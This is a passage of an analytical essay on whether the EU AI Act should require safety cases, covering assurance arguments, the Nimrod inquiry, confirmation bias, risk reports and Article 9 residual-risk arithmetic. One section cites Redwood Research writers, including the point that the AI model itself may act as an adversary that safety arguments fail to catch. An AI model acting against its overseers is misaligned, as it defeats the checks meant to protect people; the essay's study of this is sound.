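Adler and Klaes had already noticed that the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act did not consider assurance cases, the broader term for arguments of this kind. They speculated that this was because a bare duty to write and audit such cases might have been too general, and suggested that the law could instead fix the first steps of the argument and turn the resulting claims into requirements. Articles 9 to 15 of the final Act arguably do something similar, but the legislature left out the steps from "the system is safe enough" to those requirements.

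### The "missing link" for notified bodies

Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) confirm in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* that neither the final AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation mentions assurance arguments, their name for safety cases. ("Homologation" means official approval of a product.) The researchers work at two German universities and the sensor maker ifm electronic, and they write about AI in safety components of machines. They see a good assurance argument as the "missing link" between a manufacturer's files and the notified body that has to assess them.

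The approval route they describe is partly out of date. It starts with an assessment by a notified body under the Machinery Regulation, followed by further checks by a notified body under the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus has since placed AI in machines under the Machinery Regulation, so manufacturers will in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an explainer from EUROGIP, a French occupational risk prevention body. The case for assurance arguments does not depend on the old route, because under either law somebody has to read a file on a machine-learning component and decide whether it is safe enough.

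That reader has limited time and cannot repeat all the tests. Locherer and colleagues want an assessor to be able to see easily that the risk is tolerable, to examine claims, arguments and evidence one by one, and to spot weaknesses quickly. They call an argument that allows this "efficient" and give it four properties:

- Assurance-driven development and reusable artefacts. The manufacturer builds the argument alongside the system, from hazard analysis to operation, and uses tools and methods that others have already qualified.
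- Precise claims. Each safety requirement becomes a measurable property of the AI model.
- Validatable models and assumptions. The assessor can understand the model, its task and its environment, which favours simple models and small neural networks over large, unfamiliar ones.
- A rigorous chain of reasoning and evidence. The assessor can follow how the top-level claim breaks down and can evaluate the evidence at the bottom.

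The robot's four sub-claims are precise, and an assessor could examine each one on its own and find nothing wrong, because the flaw is in how they combine. The last of these properties therefore probably matters most, and it is also the one a technical file is least likely to have by default.

Locherer and colleagues also explain how to keep an argument valid after a system is sold. They use safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the argument still holds, whereas ordinary performance indicators measure a property of the system, such as the share of people it detects. In their example, a person detector raises an alarm if it misses somebody in more than a set number of successive frames, for example five. The manufacturer then has to look for the cause and update the system. Because a detector cannot detect its own misses, an indicator like this needs a second source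 of information, such as a light barrier at the entrance.

Indicators can track assumptions as well. If people enter the robot's area 3,000 times a year instead of 1,000, the calculated risk triples, and the manufacturer can learn this from a simple counter before anyone is hurt. Adler and Klaes expect such indicators to help authorities with market surveillance and to reveal dangerous situations nobody foresaw. A provider with a safety case would also know what to put in its post-market monitoring plan, namely the claims and assumptions that would do the most damage if false.

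When Locherer and colleagues compare their efficient argument with the Act's requirements for documentation, risk management and quality management, they find a large overlap. Building the argument requires a risk management system, and the evidence collected along the way can go straight into the technical file. This supports the idea that the two fit together, but it is a comparison on paper. The researchers did not write an argument for a real product or put one before a notified body, so it remains open whether assessors would work faster or find more faults. (The evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer is thin, as the next section explains.)

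### Argument trees for the Act's own articles

*The European Artificial Intelligence Act*, a white paper by Heidemann, Herd and colleagues (2024) from the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, starts from the text of the Act. It translates Articles 9 to 15 into quality attributes such as robustness, traceability and fairness, using a list that Kelly, Zafar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, developed from an ISO quality model. It then shows how to draw a tree in Goal Structuring Notation for an attribute.

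Their main addition is the design contract, which divides the argument among the companies in a supply chain. Each company guarantees certain properties of its part if certain assumptions hold. In one example, a robot that inspects components must stop when a person comes near. The developer of the person detector guarantees that its output is not biased against any protected group, on the assumption that the training data represent the people who will work near the robot. That assumption can become a technical requirement for whoever supplies the data.

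Contracts of this kind could help the recruitment providers that Punzi and colleagues describe, who depend on another company's model. The providers could at least ask the model's developer for a guarantee and its conditions. Adler and Klaes see a limit to this approach, because organisations differ in what they know and in which counterarguments they are good at finding. If a supplier hides the details of its argument to protect trade secrets, fewer people can look for mistakes in it.

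The white paper gives three examples: traceability for a parking system, fairness for the inspection robot, and explainability for a brain-computer interface. They show that the notation can handle the Act's requirements, including ones largely unrelated to physical safety. However, each tree ends in a quality attribute. By the standard of Buhl and colleagues, these are arguments about the product, and someone would still have to explain why a traceable, fair and explainable system is also safe enough. Article 9 requires acceptable residual risk, but the attributes assigned to it are risk identification, testability and value alignment.

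*A GSN-Based Requirement Analysis of the EU AI Regulation*, by Yutaka Matsuno and three co-authors, also applies Goal Structuring Notation to the Act. The bibliography site researchr lists it among the 2025 workshop papers of SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety. The notation suits the task because the Act's articles state goals and let the provider decide how to meet them.

### The cost for small firms

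Supporters of requiring a structured argument partly agree that it would be too expensive for small providers. Locherer and colleagues expect large companies to recover the cost of qualified tools and reusable methods over time, but warn that smaller ones might face serious financial and staffing problems. Adler and Klaes consider assurance cases cost-efficient in one respect, because a company can concentrate on the measures that contribute to safety, but they concede that a checklist takes less reasoning and can therefore be faster and cheaper. An assurance case for an AI-based safety function also requires expertise in safety engineering and data science, and people with a strong background in both are extremely rare.

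EU policy is moving toward simpler documentation, and requiring a full safety case would cancel out much of the relief that smaller firms get from the Omnibus's simplified form.

The burden would depend on what the duty covers. Providers would mainly have to add the reasoning, because the Act already requires tests, a risk process and monitoring, which supply most of the evidence. For the robot, the reasoning consists of four sub-claims, a multiplication, a few assumptions, and the objection about the blocked camera with its response, all of which fit on two pages. A small firm with a simple product could probably manage that. A firm whose product depends on another company's large model would find it harder, since it may not know enough about the model to make precise claims.

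Shared material could lower the cost further. Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates and demonstrate their approach on a system that evaluates government tenders. Wolny and colleagues propose a public reference example for an autonomous machine, where anyone could raise objections and add responses. At the time of their paper, small manufacturers had no detailed safety case for AI in machinery to copy.

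Language models can do part of the writing. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) discusses using them to draft parts of an argument and match those parts with evidence. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) describes a tool that searches a company's technical documentation and uses the results to generate claims, arguments and evidence. The researchers tried it on a wildfire monitoring system from Catalink, for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which also requires manufacturers to demonstrate compliance through technical documentation. A provider under the AI Act would start from similar material.

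Review is harder to automate. According to the same paper, language models acting as judges often struggle with the finer points of technical reasoning, although *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores their use for reviewing assurance cases. A tool that works from the documentation is also limited by gaps in it. If nobody has recorded where the arm can block the camera, the tool has no passage to retrieve. A capable model might still raise the possibility, but someone who understands the machine would have to check, and a small firm may not employ such a person.

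## The view that safety cases are a poor remedy

Even if small firms could afford to write structured arguments and have them reviewed, their products might be no safer. Some people who have investigated accidents, or who write safety cases for a living, think these documents often give false comfort and take time away from safety work. Many of them cite the loss of a British military aircraft in 2006.

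### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in the lower fuselage, where the crew could not reach the fire and there was no automatic system to put it out. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry. His paper *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) traces the causes to poor design from the 1960s onwards and to fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that caused no concern.

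The aircraft had a safety case, which the Ministry of Defence had outsourced in 2004-05 to the original manufacturers. They charged several hundred thousand pounds and concluded that the Nimrod was safe, although they had left 40 percent of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. They had not dealt with the lack of fire suppression in a part of the fuselage where fuel and hot pipes lay close together. The handover and sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". Nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

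Haddon-Cave concluded that military safety cases had led to a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote many of them, often making them long to justify their fees, and gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Safety cases for old aircraft described the original design and ignored decades of wear. Auditors checked the process rather than the substance. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector testified that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

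Haddon-Cave's most basic criticism was that safety case writers set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. He therefore proposed renaming the documents "risk cases". The armed forces would write one concise risk case themselves for each type of aircraft, with help from the people who fly and maintain it, and support it with a single risk register. He agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety engineers at the University of York, that such a document should argue that the risks are under control and show where more work is needed. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the Ministry of Defence has since reviewed the idea and rejected it.

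The Nimrod safety case failed badly, but it is a single example that became famous because the aircraft crashed, and nobody knows how many accidents better safety cases have prevented. The manufacturers also wrote the Nimrod case decades after designing the aircraft, and McDermid and Kelly consider it counterproductive to reconstruct a safety case so late. A provider can avoid this problem by writing the argument while it builds the system. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable".

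One trap he describes, taken from Kelly, would be easy to fall into under the AI Act. The writer draws a diagram in which one box claims that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and refers the reader to the hazard log, although the reasoning is more complicated than that. A provider could put the same box on top of its Article 9 risk register, and a reviewer would learn nothing from it beyond what is already in the register.

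### Confirmation bias

*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) uses "safety case" only for an argument that a system is safe. Leveson's best-known objection is that writing such an argument invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. The robot arm, for example, stops when its camera detects a person. An engineer who has to prove that the arm is safe will send people past the camera and record that it detected them. But the arm sometimes blocks the camera's view, and an engineer who has to find out how it could injure someone is more likely to notice this.

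*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists another problem that Leveson raised, assurance after the fact. When a company writes the safety case for a finished system, a serious flaw is expensive to fix, which gives the engineers more reason not to find one. In testimony to the US Senate, reproduced in MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson used Nimrod as an example of a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it so.

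*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case without confirmation bias. The usual remedy is to have somebody look for reasons why the system may be unsafe, and some researchers recommend a full "countercase" that argues for the opposite conclusion. This requires people who are good at criticising arguments, and Haddon-Cave, again following Kelly, notes that they are too often missing.

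The safety consultant Peter Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, accepts that confirmation bias is a problem and thinks the remedy is a capable regulator that challenges each safety case. He adds that showing something is safe is just as hard under prescriptive rules, which in effect carry a promise that companies will be safe if they comply. Wilkinson helped build the British and Australian offshore regimes, so he is not neutral, but he seems to be right to dispute an important claim of Leveson's, that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced "much higher accident rates". He found no source for this in her paper and says that the published North Sea data do not support it. Even a high rate would prove little, since offshore drilling is dangerous under any kind of regulation.

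### One-off arguments and long documents

Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues (2010), in *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases*, doubt that regulators, who are supposed to challenge safety cases, can tell good ones from bad ones. They compare software with concrete. A Canadian building standard requires the concrete in certain structures to have a compressive strength of at least 20 megapascals after 28 days, which any competent inspector can check. Safety cases, by contrast, differ so much from one another that an inspector has little chance to build up expertise. Maibaum and colleagues do not believe that regulators could cope with hundreds of them. They like safety cases as a way to structure an argument, but they want prescriptive rules for the evidence and analysis that go into it.

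For most AI systems, nobody can yet write the equivalent of the rule for concrete. The draft European standard on AI risk management leaves the acceptable level of risk to the provider, and engineers lack the decades of experience with machine learning that would justify a fixed number. Prescriptive rules also have a drawback when nobody has written down the argument behind them. Developers of aviation software follow a standard called DO-178C. Rushby observes in *Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments* that it seems to work, because there have been no incidents due to flaws in how developers implemented the software. But he adds that nobody really knows why, which makes it hard to predict whether it will still work when aircraft and development methods change. The last revision took ten years.

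Engineers who write safety cases have more mundane complaints. In railway signalling, a safety case is meant to summarise a continuous process of finding and controlling hazards. In practice, Weits and Stanghellini write in *Misuse of safety cases* (2019), the work is often organised around the document. Staff postpone checks until the safety case needs them, leave out work that would not appear in it, and spend the last weeks before the deadline collecting reports and checking references. Once an independent assessor has approved the safety case, changing the system can require a new assessment, so companies avoid changes. In one example, a minor calculation error led to a restriction on when signalling staff could manually cancel a train's route, which stayed in place for a long time because the project team decided not to update the approved system.

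Weits and Stanghellini admit they have simplified and exaggerated their examples. Still, the problem could be worse for AI, where a provider may want to update its model several times a year. They suggest keeping all safety records up to date in one place, so that a safety case becomes a snapshot of them. A rail engineer they quote thinks ten pages and two weeks should then be enough.

Offshore safety cases now run to between 400 and 800 pages, according to Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation*, a report on a June 2026 meeting of around 30 senior practitioners and regulators. Very few of the workers these documents are meant to protect will ever read one. Companies write them to satisfy the regulator and are reluctant to revise them, because a revision reopens questions that both sides had settled. The report also notes that different inspectors reach different conclusions about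 the same installation, as Maibaum and colleagues would expect. It mentions better models too, such as the Sellafield nuclear site, which presents its reasoning at three levels of depth for three audiences.

### Risk reports instead of safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how developers can use AI systems safely even if they cannot trust them. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he argues that AI companies should publish risk reports, which compile the evidence on how likely a company's AI is to cause a catastrophe now or in the near future. A report would cover security incidents, model misbehavior, whether the company kept its own commitments, what employees think of the situation, and which risks nobody has enough evidence to rule out. The writers would present the strongest arguments for and against the AI being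 dangerous, but they would not have to conclude that it is safe or even state a level of risk.

Greenblatt does not expect companies to write serious safety cases about the risks that worry him most. He also thinks the task would harm researchers' judgement, because they would be looking for reasons why a model is safe. In his view, the company would very likely go ahead even without a good safety case, so the document would mainly serve to make the company look good. Because experts disagree considerably about the risks of powerful AI, he finds it more useful to give outsiders the evidence than the company's argument.

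Greenblatt raises the main counterargument himself. A company that has to make a safety case and fails cannot show that its AI is safe, which sounds like a reason to pause. If it only has to report evidence of danger, it can hardly look for any and still conclude that there is no compelling evidence of risk, which sounds like permission to go ahead. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but he expects that they would write bad safety cases and that these would not alarm the public enough to force anyone to act.

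Greenblatt would keep some of the idea. He thinks companies should announce when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety, and should perhaps write a safety case to be included and criticised in the risk report. A reader of the essay commented that calling the document a risk report would hardly make researchers more willing to write about extreme dangers. This objection has some merit, and Greenblatt concedes that companies could play down their concerns in either kind of document. But a risk report differs from a safety case in more than name, because its writers have no duty to reach a favourable conclusion.

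His colleague Buck Shlegeris questions the analogy with other industries. Engineers understand the many parts of an aircraft, and their main difficulty is managing the complexity. The catastrophes that AI companies want to prevent involve an adversary, either a person who misuses the model or the model itself.

The robot arm shows why that matters. Suppose its detector misses the 1 in 1,000 people who wear a jacket with a certain pattern. The maker's risk calculation holds as long as people dress without thinking about the camera. But someone who wants to get past the camera and finds out about the jacket will succeed every time, and 3,000 successful tests with ordinary visitors would have given no warning of this.

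One reply to Shlegeris was that it is useful to know when developers cannot make a good safety case, because this shows how far they are from the safety people expect of aircraft. His point also applies less to many systems covered by the AI Act. A person detector in a factory has to deal with poor light and tired workers, but the workers are not trying to defeat it. A recruitment tool falls somewhere in between, since applicants have good reason to find out what it rewards.

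### Safety over the whole life of a system

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York defend safety cases but think that AI researchers have borrowed only part of the method. Most of the safety cases these researchers have sketched for frontier AI justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that the developer tested it and found no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aerospace system is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development. Tests, such as checking what happens when a bird hits a propeller, are only one step among many.

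A safety case in this tradition accompanies a system from the start of development until its owner retires it. Suppose a model might help someone make a biological weapon because it learned the relevant science from its training data. The developer cannot filter out all of this material, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and records who accepted the remaining risk. The York researchers also criticise the arguments in some existing sketches. One offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two.

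They believe this also answers Greenblatt's objection. He wants companies to collect evidence about risks, and companies building a proper safety case would do so throughout development. This answers part of his objection well. A team that records hazards from the start will find it harder to make up a flattering story at the end, and it can still change the training data when it finds a problem.

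However, such a record would not change what a company gains from a favourable conclusion, or stop it from leaving out awkward evidence. Feakins and colleagues' example argument starts from the goal that the AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", so its writers would still begin with the conclusion they hope to reach. The example draws on published research rather than a developer's own records, so it cannot show how well the method would work under commercial pressure.

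The AI Act is closer to the York researchers' approach than the frontier sketches are, because both that approach and Article 9 cover the system's whole life and put safe design first.

### The evidence that safety cases work

Much of the evidence consists of opinions. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra on the perceived benefits and disadvantages of the British safety case rules. Vectra found good support for the view that the rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. Views on safety culture were mixed but mostly positive, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost.

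The Health Foundation, a British charity, published a review of safety cases in 2012 that covered six safety-critical industries, according to its *A proactive approach to safety management* (2013). The charity's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* lists potential benefits, including more structured thinking about risk and better communication. It also lists dangers, including that safety cases become a paper exercise, lose touch with everyday practice, or are written by the wrong people. These lists are plausible, but we cannot tell from them how often the benefits or problems occur.

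In a report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases from a range of fields and reviewed methods for evaluating such cases. Their later NASA report, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), examined effectiveness. It identified seven claims about the value of assurance cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and offer a more efficient path to certification. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) point out in *Safety Cases* that these results rest entirely on a literature review and interviews. The literature contains very little systematic empirical work.

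Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". This carries some weight, because all three work at York, where researchers developed much of the method. They found little serious research on whether the money and effort would do more good elsewhere. In their view, a safety case almost always has some effect, if only because it takes money away from other safety work. But they note that nobody has answered the same question for most other safety activities, so it makes more sense to ask where and how a safety case does better than the alternatives.

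A controlled study would be difficult because serious accidents are rare. Such a study might compare 10,000 robot arms with a safety case and 10,000 without, each running for a year. If the usual rate is one serious injury per 1,000 years of operation and safety cases halve it, there would be about five injuries in the first group and ten in the second, a difference that could easily arise by chance. A cheaper experiment would be to plant faults in a technical file, give it to two groups of assessors, with a structured argument for only one group, and count the faults each group finds.

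The most informative recent study, *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023), evaluated a programme in which teams at nine British hospital sites wrote safety cases for parts of their clinical work, such as prescribing medicines to newly admitted patients. The researchers held 143 interviews and analysed 13 safety cases. The work helped the teams identify hazards, some of them previously hidden. Among the safety cases that gave a number of hazards, the median was 22.

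However, none of the 13 made an unambiguous claim of safety with a strong argument behind it. Some teams listed their activities instead of saying how safe the system now was. No team explicitly discussed whether it had reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable, although that was the point of the exercise. One senior manager wondered how a safety case differed from the hospital's risk register.

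The teams consisted of clinical staff who were new to the method, and no regulator was waiting for the documents, so a company with safety engineers might do better. Liberati and colleagues also could not establish whether patients became safer. But their findings are relevant to confirmation bias. One team reported 99 ways its part of the system could fail and wrote that it needed a radical redesign. One participant in the programme recalled a team telling the hospital's board that its processes were unsafe. Some teams hoped such news would bring them attention and resources from senior managers, whereas a company that wants to sell a product has the opposite incentive. The writers' incentives may therefore matter more than the document's format.

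### Do the same objections apply to compliance documents?

Most of the objections to safety cases also apply to AI Act documentation. A provider under the Act also writes for an official reader, has a product to sell, and may hire consultants who have never seen the system in use. In the study by Sovrano and colleagues, adding a few paragraphs about human oversight changed a checking tool's answer from "no" to "yes", although nobody had changed the system. Providers will also have a reason to leave an approved system as it is, because a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. There is even less evidence for the safety benefits of this documentation than for those of safety cases, since no provider has to produce it before December 2027.

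The complaint that inspectors look at processes instead of products applies more to compliance documents than to safety cases, which at least have to end in a claim about how safe the product is. Maibaum and colleagues argue that inspectors check the process because they can, while evidence about the product is difficult to examine. In *On Software Certification*, Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford contrast this with the certification of baby walkers, which depends on precisely defined tests with measurable outcomes. Tests make up only a small part of the Luxembourg and Swedish researchers' list of checks for the AI Act, and the one harmonised standard so far is about quality management.

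The doubts about one-off arguments apply more to safety cases than to technical files. Every technical file covers the same nine points, so an official who has read many of them knows where to look. But while most of the standards are missing, providers choose many of their own metrics and thresholds, and the official has to judge each choice individually.

The Act's starting point is less prone to confirmation bias than a safety case's, because Article 9 requires the provider to identify risks, which is what Haddon-Cave wants engineers to do first. But the same provider then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and records the result in a file that is supposed to demonstrate compliance. In the Spanish agency's example of a system for promotions, the remaining risk of a data leak is exactly at the limit the provider had set. If the provider had rated the likelihood 2 instead of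 1, the risk would have been twice the limit, and the provider would have had to do more to reduce it.

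## What has to be shown: conformity or acceptable risk

The provider in the Spanish agency's example set its own limit, rated its own risk and accepted the result. Whether that is enough depends on what the finished file has to show. A provider uses the EU declaration of conformity to assert that its system meets the Act's requirements, and the top-level claim of a safety case to assert that the system is safe enough.

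The claims of conformity and acceptable risk overlap because Article 9(5) requires the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system to be "judged to be acceptable" (European Commission's consolidated text). A provider that has not reached this judgement cannot truthfully declare conformity. But a risk judged acceptable may still be too high. A court would be unlikely to accept a careless judgement, although the wording gives it little basis for deciding what counts as careless.

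### The judgement in Article 9(5)

The paragraph does not specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable. Presumably the provider does, since it has to run the risk management system. *The European Union's AI Act*, a critical account of the law, objects that many of the Act's key provisions "delegate critical regulatory tasks largely to AI providers themselves" without adequate oversight. The provider also bears little of the risk. If the promotion system leaks data or underrates people, the employees suffer, and Article 9 gives them no say in which risks are acceptable.

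The paragraph gives no measure either. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), a paper on governing autonomous systems, notes that the Act requires an assessment of acceptability without fully determining the principles behind it. Its own approach includes asking whether the harm a system can do has credible limits. For the promotion system, such a limit might be that the employer can reverse any decision within a month.

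Article 9(5) does not explicitly require providers to give reasons for judging residual risk acceptable. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann infers from the word "judged" that providers should be able to explain why the remaining risks are minor, or why safeguards and benefits outweigh them. This inference is sensible, because without an explanation nobody can tell a judgement from a preference. The checklist by Punzi and colleagues explicitly requires such reasons from recruitment providers. They have to define "acceptable residual risk", then explain why the risk from each hazard is acceptable and why the overall risk is acceptable. A good explanation of why the overall risk is acceptable would be the top-level argument of a safety case, but the Act does not require one in those terms.

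### Risks that fall outside the article

Article 9(3) leaves out risks that the provider cannot "reasonably" reduce through design or technical information, but the exclusion is limited. A risk that the provider can only halve is still covered, and the remaining half counts as residual risk. A broad reading of "information" would also cover most risks, because a provider can warn its customers about almost anything.

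The Act's risk management requirements exclude risks that no design choice or warning would reduce. For example, if most large employers buy the same recruitment tool, an applicant whom it underrates is rejected by all of them. This part of the harm comes from how widely the tool is used, which its provider cannot change through design.

If "reasonably" in Article 9(3) refers to cost, a risk that is very expensive to reduce falls outside Article 9 altogether, and the provider need not judge whether it is acceptable. Teichmann, by contrast, holds that a provider that cannot reduce a risk to an acceptable level, even with state-of-the-art measures, should not deploy the system. His view fits the Act's purpose better, but on a literal reading paragraph 3 excludes the risks that are hardest to reduce. The top-level claim of a safety case covers such risks unless the developer openly excludes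 them from its scope.

### How far a provider must reduce a risk

The Commission's April 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable. A provider can always add one more measure, and the test sets no stopping point.

Their evidence came from medical devices, where EU law already used the same phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to a risk management standard that let manufacturers take costs into account, and the European edition then ruled out economic considerations. The industry group for notified bodies reported uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk". Some consultants advised manufacturers to put their cost calculations in a separate document. The strict test therefore encouraged companies to leave out of the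 file part of their real reasoning, which a safety case is meant to record.

A 2017 regulation on medical devices relaxed the test by letting manufacturers stop reducing risk when further reduction would worsen the balance between benefit and risk. For instance, they do not have to reduce the power of an electrosurgical device so far that it no longer works. The Commission copied the phrase "as far as possible" into its AI proposal but left out this qualification.

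In practice, assessors of medical devices accept state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a manufacturer has done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino feared that doing the same for AI would leave decisions about risk to standards committees and large technology companies. They cited Google, which announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, to avoid falling behind OpenAI.

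The Council and the Parliament both proposed changes to Article 9. Comparing those they describe with the final text shows what survived:

| Proposed change | Proposed by | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only risks that design or technical information can reasonably reduce | Council | Yes, Article 9(3) |
| Cover only the risks "most likely to occur" | Council | No |
| Limit the search to "reasonably foreseeable" risks | Parliament | Yes, together with known risks |
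| Reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" instead of "as far as possible" | Parliament | Yes, Article 9(5)(a) |
| Require that residual risk be "reasonably judged" acceptable | Parliament | Only "judged" |
| Involve experts and outside stakeholders where relevant | Parliament | No |
| Weigh measures against the system's benefits and goals | Parliament | No |

The legislature adopted several limits on how much work a provider has to do. It left out the three proposed changes in the table that would have affected the final judgement: the word "reasonably", input from outside parties and the comparison with benefits.

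Taken literally, "as far as technically feasible" is hardly less strict than "as far as possible", since many safety measures are feasible but prohibitively expensive. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought the phrase workable only if other references to reasonableness softened it. As a compromise, they suggested the British test, under which companies must reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable". A company may leave out a safety measure only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. On some accounts, the greater the risk, the larger the disproportion has to be.

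The robot arm shows how the tests differ. Suppose the maker values a serious injury at €1 million and is considering a second camera, which costs €30,000 and would prevent 0.02 serious injuries over the arm's life. The benefit is then €20,000. (All these figures are invented.)

- Under an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, the maker can leave the camera out, because it costs more than it saves.
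- Under the British test it has to install the camera, because a cost of 1.5 times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate.
- A third camera would also cost €30,000 but prevent only 0.0002 injuries, a benefit of €200. The British test lets the maker stop here, since the cost is 150 times the benefit.
- "As far as possible" requires the third camera as well, and so does "as far as technically feasible" on a literal reading.

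Teichmann reads the British test into Article 9(5), which would give providers a workable point at which to stop reducing risk. However, the paragraph mentions neither cost nor disproportion, and the legislature did not use the word "reasonably" there, although it had that word available. Legal scholars also disagree about whether a system's benefits count. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* says the underlying objective of the Act's risk-based approach is to balance the benefits of AI against the protection of health, safety and rights, which suggests that they do. But the law on medical devices expressly mentions the ratio of benefit to risk, and Article 9 does not. While this remains unsettled, a provider that stops before the third camera would be wise to record why.

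Even a clear rule for when to stop reducing risk would not show that the remaining risk is acceptable. According to Buhl and colleagues, other industries commonly divide risks into three regions. Risks in the highest region are always unacceptable, and those in the lowest need no further work. The test of reasonable practicability applies only to risks in between. Article 9 sets no limit above which a risk is always unacceptable, although Teichmann compares the highest region with the practices that the Act bans.

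### Compliant systems that still present a risk

Some legal scholars read Article 9 as a backstop to the other requirements. Good training data, logs and human oversight reduce dangers that many AI systems share. Article 9 then requires the provider to identify the risks that remain in its own system and reduce them further, or abandon the project if they remain unacceptable. On this reading, a provider that has met every other requirement still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) likewise treats the requirements as means of reducing risk to an acceptable level.

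Article 82 provides a further backstop for high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. According to the European Commission's *Article 82* page, a national market surveillance authority that finds such a system must require the provider or another responsible company to remove the risk within a set period. The company must correct all the affected systems it has put on the EU market.

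This is puzzling at first. Every system presents some risk, so the article presumably means an unacceptable one, and Article 9 should already have ruled that out. There are at least four ways in which a compliant system could still present such a risk:

- The provider could not reasonably reduce the risk, so Article 9(3) excluded it.
- Nobody could reasonably have foreseen it before the system went on sale.
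- The provider knew of the risk and judged it acceptable on defensible grounds, but the authority disagrees.
- The risk concerns a public interest other than health, safety or fundamental rights, and Article 9 does not cover it.

The legislature conceded in Article 82 that conformity does not guarantee safety. This weakens the view that the legislature has already made the safety argument for every system that meets the requirements. The concession is modest, though, because any approval can turn out to be wrong, and a regulator that relied on safety cases would need a similar power to act against approved systems.

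The third situation matters most here, because the provider and the authority are looking at the same risk. If the file contains only the provider's verdict, the authority can do little more than substitute its own. If the file also contains the reasons, the authority can point to the step it rejects, and the provider can fix or defend it.

### Forty acceptable hazards

Simple arithmetic shows why the overall judgement needs reasons of its own. Suppose a machine has 40 hazards, and its provider has accepted each of them at a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year. The chance that at least one of them causes harm in a given year cannot exceed the sum of the 40 chances:

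40 × 1/10,000 = 1/250

If the hazards are independent, the true figure is only slightly lower. If they all have the same cause and always occur together, the figure is 1 in 10,000, but 40 harms happen at once. With 500 machines in use, the provider should expect about two harmful events a year. To keep the total risk for one machine at 1 in 10,000, the provider would have to reduce the risk from each hazard to an average of 1 in 400,000.

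A reader cannot learn any of this from a column of 40 acceptable ratings. Scores like the 4 in the Spanish example cannot be meaningfully added, because they rank risks rather than give probabilities. Somebody has to explain why the list of hazards is complete enough, how serious the harms are and what the hazards have in common. In a recruitment tool, for example, ten of the 40 ratings might assume that a recruiter checks every rejection. When she is on holiday, all ten risks rise together. The limit of 1 in 250 is correct only if the ratings already allow for her absence.

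The result also depends on the unit the provider uses to measure probability. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a harm can look very unlikely per use and almost certain per year. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm and the tool makes two million decisions a year, the provider should expect two cases a year. Gasiola and colleagues recommend estimating the probability in several ways, so that a provider cannot choose only the method that gives the lowest figure.

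### Fixing a number in advance

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues starts from a limit on total risk, a chance of less than 1 in 10 million a year of an event with at least 1,000 deaths. That limit is 40,000 times lower than 1 in 250, but it covers a much larger harm. If each of the 40 hazards would kill one person, the machine would cause up to 0.004 expected deaths a year. A 1 in 10 million yearly chance of an event with exactly 1,000 deaths equals 0.0001 expected deaths a year, which is only 40 times lower.

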